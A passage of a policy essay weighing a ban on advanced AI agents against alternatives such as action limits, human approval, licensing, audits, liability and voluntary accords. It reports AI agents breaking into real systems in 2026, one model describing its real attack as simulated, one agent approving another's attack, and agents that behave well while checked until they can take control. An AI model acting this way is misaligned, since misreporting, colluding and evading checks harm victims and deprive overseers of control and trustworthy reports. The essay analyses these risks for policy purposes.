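Opponents argue that chips would accumulate during a pause and make progress dangerously fast afterwards. If computing power doubled every six months, it would grow 16-fold in two years. In Gan's model, research would then restart at four times its earlier speed, leaving less time to notice a problem in one AI model before the next arrived.

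Supporters can reply that knowledge about safety would grow too. In Gan's simulation, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 7% if both pause for two years and continue safety research. However, the 7% figure holds only if the first country to build AI better than top human experts can end the danger from the other country's AI. If it can't, the chance is 79% with the pause and 99% without it.

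The result also depends on how people use the time. When the leader alone pauses for a year, the chance of catastrophe is 29% if it moves its research computing into safety, but 71% if it gives all its computing to customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

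Even so, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants companies to slow down instead. Gan's simulation shows how restraint by one country could backfire. Without a rival, a monthly limit on risk reduces the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. With a rival racing, the same limit raises the global chance from 80% to 97%. It slows the leader near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and the rival, whose systems have had less safety research, catches up.

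Slowing down evenly works better. If the leader devotes 5% of its computing to research on stronger models throughout and 25% to safety, the global chance of catastrophe falls to 41%, even though the rival never slows down. Better security could also help. If it halved the rate at which the leader's discoveries reached the rival, the leader could pause for 15 months instead of 12 without losing its lead, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 29% to 18%.

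The disagreement about handing over the lead depends on whether a careful developer could control superintelligence. Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, so it matters a great deal who builds it first. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to build it safely, in which case a careful developer could cause as much harm as a careless one. A ban would still have to stop careless developers, which is why the agreement Scher and colleagues propose allows its members to disrupt forbidden projects in other countries, though disrupting a nuclear power's project could start a war.

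### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have been trying for 13 years to agree on rules for another kind of autonomous system, weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human control. On 21 November 2026, at a United Nations conference in Geneva, they agreed to extend the talks for two years and work on a possible accord by 2028, but left open whether any rules would be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

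ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, but the effort fell short. The talks took place under a convention that 128 countries have ratified and that works by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The UN's head of disarmament called the outcome a "significant achievement". Max Tegmark, who organized the 2023 letter on pausing AI, complained that governments had agreed just to talk "for the 14th year".

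The comparison is discouraging for supporters of an agent ban, but the incentives differ. An army that has autonomous weapons expects them to harm its enemies, so it gains most when only others give them up. An uncontrolled superintelligence would also harm the country that built it, which is why a moratorium can be stable in Roussel and colleagues' game. Scher and colleagues also avoid the consensus rule by starting with two countries and adding others later, but one of the two is the United States, which opposed binding rules in Geneva.

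An agreement on agents would also have to come faster than one on weapons. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the computing needed to train a given model will fall 36-fold during the two extra years of talks on weapons.

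## Which measures short of a ban would keep more of the benefits?

A worldwide ban could take many years to negotiate. In the meantime, lawmakers can restrict agents without banning them. They could limit how long an agent works alone, require a person's approval for risky steps, license developers, make developers pay for harm their agents cause, or forbid only certain uses. All of these would keep more of the benefits than a ban would, but most depend on someone recognizing a dangerous agent before it does serious harm.

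### Limits on how long an agent acts alone

Many rules for advanced AI depend on how much computing was used in training. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) argues that this misses agents that gain much of their ability later, by using more computing on each task. A small model that compares thousands of plans before acting might be more dangerous than a larger one that acts on the first plan it generates. Limiting the computing per task would not work well either, because an agent can store the result of one task for use in another, and several copies can share the work.

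Osogami, a researcher at IBM, would instead limit how many actions an agent may take before a person steps in:

1. Developers choose which actions an agent can take, so they can leave out any that are dangerous in themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon.
2. A short series of the remaining actions is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.
3. A series of thousands or millions, chosen to reach a goal, might cause one.
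4. If experience shows that every series of up to *T* − 1 actions carries very low risk, a regulator can allow *T* actions.

Nobody would have to describe in advance what the world would look like shortly before a catastrophe. Software can record an agent's actions, but no one can observe all their effects.

A developer would give the regulator a list of the permitted actions, the proposed limit, and evidence that shorter series are safe. The limit would depend on the type of agent. With invented numbers, the duties might look like this:

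| Agent | Actions that count | Limit before a person steps in | Evidence from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meeting scheduler** | Sending or cancelling an invitation | 200 | Records of ordinary use |
| **Coding agent on a sealed-off computer** | Running a program | 1,000 | The developer's own tests |
| **Coding agent with internet access** | Contacting any outside system | 50 | Tests by outsiders, and a report on every past breach |
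| **Agent that tests the security of real networks** | Every command | 10 | As above, with a named supervisor for each test |

In one of the 2026 break-ins, an Anthropic model took more than 2,000 actions. If all of them had counted towards a limit of 50 actions between reviews, a person would have reviewed its work about 40 times and could have noticed that the target was a real company. But the reviewer would have needed to check the model's actions as well as its own account, which described everything as simulated.

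An agent's actions are hard to count because it can write a script containing 10,000 commands and run it as a single action. Osogami suggests counting only actions that affect something outside the agent, but this solves the problem only if the regulator counts everything the script does. The paper also proposes that an agent count its own actions and stop at the limit, but leaves open how to make sure that it stops. A separate program that the agent can't alter would be a more reliable counter.

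Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. If it were taken literally and each extra action required a month of evidence, raising a limit from 100 to 2,000 actions would take 158 years. Doubling the limit every month would take five months, but each increase would rest on weaker evidence.

Records of safe use are also better at ruling out common failures than rare ones. If an agent completes *n* runs without serious harm, and later runs resemble those, a regulator can be 95% confident that the chance of serious harm is below about 3/*n* per run. After 30,000 clean runs, that limit is one in 10,000. If customers start a million runs a day, up to 100 a day could still end in serious harm. That may be acceptable if the harm is a lost database, but not if it is a catastrophe.

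Osogami would count the actions of cooperating agents together, but has no solution for agents that start cooperating by chance. This gap is serious because nobody planned the cooperation behind the attack on Hugging Face.

### Approval of risky steps by a person

A rule could also require human approval based on the action an agent is about to take, regardless of the agent's record. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions on a task, and 20 of them are hard to undo, such as deleting records or publishing software. A person who spent 30 seconds reviewing every action would need almost 17 hours. Reviewing only the 20 for three minutes each would take an hour and give each decision six times as much time.

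People are bad at supervising machines that are nearly always right. American investigators found that the safety driver in Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018 had been looking at a phone. Someone who has approved 500 harmless requests from an AI agent may not read the next one carefully.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect AI to become harder to supervise as its abilities pull further ahead of the supervisor's. Their plan for safely building AI that matches highly skilled adults, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), uses AI to help people check other AI. That would save time, but the checking system might share the agent's blind spots.

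Approval also has to come from someone with the authority to give it. One of OpenAI's agents approved another agent's attack. Developers could prevent this by sending approval requests through a channel that agents can't write to.

### Licences and outside audits

A licensing office or an outside auditor could ask a developer for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of safety case against deliberate misuse. A developer can show that a model lacks the ability to cause the harm, or that testers tried hard to get past its safeguards and failed. The testers should have advantages an outsider would lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may spend much more time trying.

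Licensing could remove more danger than an audit because the regulator can refuse permission, but it also causes more delay. If an office took three months to approve each new version of an agent, customers would get every improvement three months late, including safety improvements. Separate approvals may also discourage experimentation, as they did with golden rice, where breeders tried fewer genetic insertions because each one needed its own approval.

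The value of an audit depends heavily on who does it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a firm might help design a company's safeguards and then judge them, or agree to examine so little that a favorable report means almost nothing. Customers might still read that report as approval of the whole system. Desai runs an audit firm and would gain from stricter standards, but auditors do face this conflict of interest. They need the freedom to publish unfavorable findings about the companies that pay them.

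### Liability and compulsory insurance

Making developers pay for harm leaves people free to use any agent and gives companies a reason to find dangers that regulators overlook. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class-action lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI broke a California law on computer access, and that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. Anthropic has warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply.

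A company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a developer is worth $1 billion, and its agent has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. A $20 million safeguard would halve that chance, which would prevent $500 million of damage on average. The developer would save only $5 million on average, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard.

Compulsory insurance could help. If the law required $10 billion of cover, the safeguard would save the insurer $50 million on average, and the insurer could offer a discount large enough to make the safeguard worth buying. But an insurer has to estimate the 1% risk without any record of past catastrophes, and no insurer could compensate people for extinction.

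### Limited trials and bans on one use

In a limited trial, a few agents work under close supervision before a company may run many. This produces evidence that a total ban would not, and keeps most mistakes small. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit is a version of this, and so is Waymo's practice of testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. A trial needs monitoring that catches failures quickly, and it works badly if an agent behaves well on a small scale but differently once it is widely used.

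A ban on a single use gives up the fewest benefits. California's freeway ban, for example, still let Waymo carry passengers on other streets. Osogami notes that the United States and China have agreed to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, a prohibition that gives up little benefit and could prevent a great deal of harm.

But such a ban controls what customers do with agents. A law against using agents for crime would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, because nobody was trying to use agents to commit them.

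| Measure | Danger it could remove | Use it leaves | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit on actions** | Long chains of errors; some attempts to escape control | Most short tasks; long ones with interruptions | A sound way to count, and agents that stop |
| **Human approval** | Irreversible mistakes that a person can recognize | Most, if only risky steps need approval | Alert, competent reviewers |
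| **Licensing** | Dangers that tests reveal before release | Most, after a delay | Good tests and a well-staffed office |
| **Outside audits** | Neglected safeguards | Nearly all | Independent auditors with full access |
| **Liability and insurance** | Harms that courts can trace and companies can pay for | Nearly all | Clear law and usable risk estimates |
| **Limited trials** | Common failures | A little at first, then more | Fast detection and a way to stop |
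| **Ban on one use** | Deliberate use in the most dangerous places | Everything else | A use that inspectors can identify |

### What was in force at the end of 2026

The United States relied mainly on promises. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor what their models can do, keep them from hacking other systems, hire outside assessors and have an independent board committee review the results. Duball reports no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He expected the companies to be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he also planned a ten-person board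 to oversee AI safety.

The accord had no dates until December, when the companies and the administration agreed on several. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

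The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Desai points out that it also doesn't define who may do the work or what counts as independent, so a company could meet the December deadline by hiring a friendly auditor for a very small task.

The federal government also had a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, but kept it confidential, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the review was strict. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework.

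The EU's AI Act is binding and places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities". It presumes a model has these if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026).

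Reuters reported in December, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over their agents' break-ins. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that some lawyers think a research exemption excludes internal testing from the law. If they are right, Europe's powers would not cover the stage at which those agents did their damage.

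Some companies have let outside evaluators work inside them. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto a report. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organizations, each working on agreed subjects. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Evaluators with this access can examine systems that never reach the public, including models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. However, they are there by the company's invitation, and neither arrangement gives them the power to stop a project.

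### Promises to pause

In 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, also pledged to stop if their safeguards fell behind. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes the British minister Michelle Donelan as saying that they would not develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". Each company decides for itself how much mitigation is sufficient.

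In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited the decision in a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026).

The main argument for dropping such a promise is that a careful company that stops alone gives the lead to less careful rivals. Gan's simulation partly supports this, since a risk ceiling on the leader alone made a catastrophe more likely. But a one-year pause by the leader made a catastrophe much less likely if the leader spent the time on safety research. A company far enough ahead could do a lot of good by pausing alone. A company only slightly ahead has a better excuse for not pausing, but a law that also covered its rivals would remove that excuse.

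Companies sometimes pause without a rule requiring it, as OpenAI did with reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face attack. The public must then trust the company to decide when to end the pause, while customers and investors press it to resume.

### Why supporters of a ban reject these measures

Most alternatives to a ban assume that someone can tell a dangerous agent from a safe one. A regulator who raises the limit on an agent's actions relies on its past good behavior, a licensing office relies on tests, and an insurer relies on past insurance claims. If Cohen and colleagues are right that a capable agent would behave well until it had a real chance to take control, all three would approve it.

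Combining the measures would help much less if they all missed the same agents. Five independent checks that each catch 90% of dangerous agents would together miss one in 100,000. But if the same agents evade all five, because they recognize when someone is checking, the five together would still miss one in ten.

Shah and colleagues also assume that AI's abilities don't jump suddenly as developers add computing power and research, so that experience with one model is a useful guide to the next. Osogami's rule needs a similar assumption about longer series of actions. Both assumptions may hold for years and then fail. Shah and colleagues leave the new risks from superintelligence for future work, so their plan doesn't address the concerns of campaigners who want to ban superintelligence.

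Supporters of a ban also doubt that binding rules will ever arrive. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the accord and circulated the draft. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", but Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse. Voluntary promises can give politicians a reason to put off binding rules. Meanwhile, more businesses come to depend on agents, which makes any later restriction more expensive.

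This is a strong case against relying on the accord. It is weaker against compulsory licensing, because a Congress that would not pass licensing is even less likely to pass a ban. Some bans also need good tests. Under S. 5493, officials would have to test whether a model has a forbidden trait, and nobody can safely end a moratorium without evidence that agents have become safe.

Inspectors can enforce a ceiling on training computation by counting operations. They don't need to judge whether a model is honest, so an agent can't get around the rule by behaving well. This matters most for systems much more capable than today's, where missing a single warning might cause permanent harm. It matters less for a customer-service bot, because people can find and correct its mistakes.

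### How to make a ban cheaper

Lawmakers who choose a ban can still reduce the benefits lost to it. Suppose agents, including more capable future ones, would yield $500 billion of benefits a year, with $400 billion of that coming from agents no more capable than today's. These figures and those in the table below are all invented. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

| Design | Cost per year | Length | Total cost |
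|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban every agent** | $500 billion | 10 years | $5,000 billion |
| **Ban only agents more capable than today's** | $100 billion | 10 years | $1,000 billion |
| **Exempt uses worth $30 billion a year** | $70 billion | 10 years | $700 billion |
| **End the ban after three years** | $70 billion | 3 years | $210 billion |
| **Spend $10 billion a year on safety research** | $80 billion | 3 years | $240 billion |

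Narrowing the ban to exempt existing agents would keep the most benefit, because those agents supply most of it. They would still pose dangers, including break-ins like those of 2026, so lawmakers would still need graded rules for the agents they allow.

Exemptions are harder to limit to their intended use. A hospital group might get permission to use a forbidden model for drug research, but the same model could still write code to attack computer networks. Shah and colleagues report that researchers have so far been unable to remove a dangerous ability from a model completely. An exemption would be safer if it specified who could use the model and for what purpose, and required them to run it in a monitored facility.

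If a ban has an expiry date, lawmakers have to look at the evidence again, but companies also know how long they have to wait. They could spend a three-year ban buying chips and lobbying against renewal. Without an expiry date, a ban might outlast the danger because nobody gets around to repealing it. A legislature could set a date for a compulsory vote and require an independent report on the evidence beforehand. If the ban ended, regulators could initially set a low limit on the newly legal agents' actions, so that the computing power companies had accumulated over years did not all come into use at once.

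An achievable condition for lifting the ban would name who decides whether it has been met and what evidence they need. Officials could start by checking how well the tests work. One team would secretly train some models to misbehave, and auditors would try to pick them out from a larger group. In the earlier example of a one-period ban, waiting was worthwhile only if the test caught more than 71% of dangerous agents, so a method that found half of the models trained to misbehave would not be good enough. Finding nearly all of them would be encouraging, though a very capable agent might hide its aims better than any model that people had trained to hide them.

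Meeting such a condition would probably take more safety research. Lawmakers could let approved researchers study the banned models in sealed facilities and require AI companies to pay for the work. The companies would have a strong interest in the research succeeding, because they could not sell stronger agents until the judges were satisfied.
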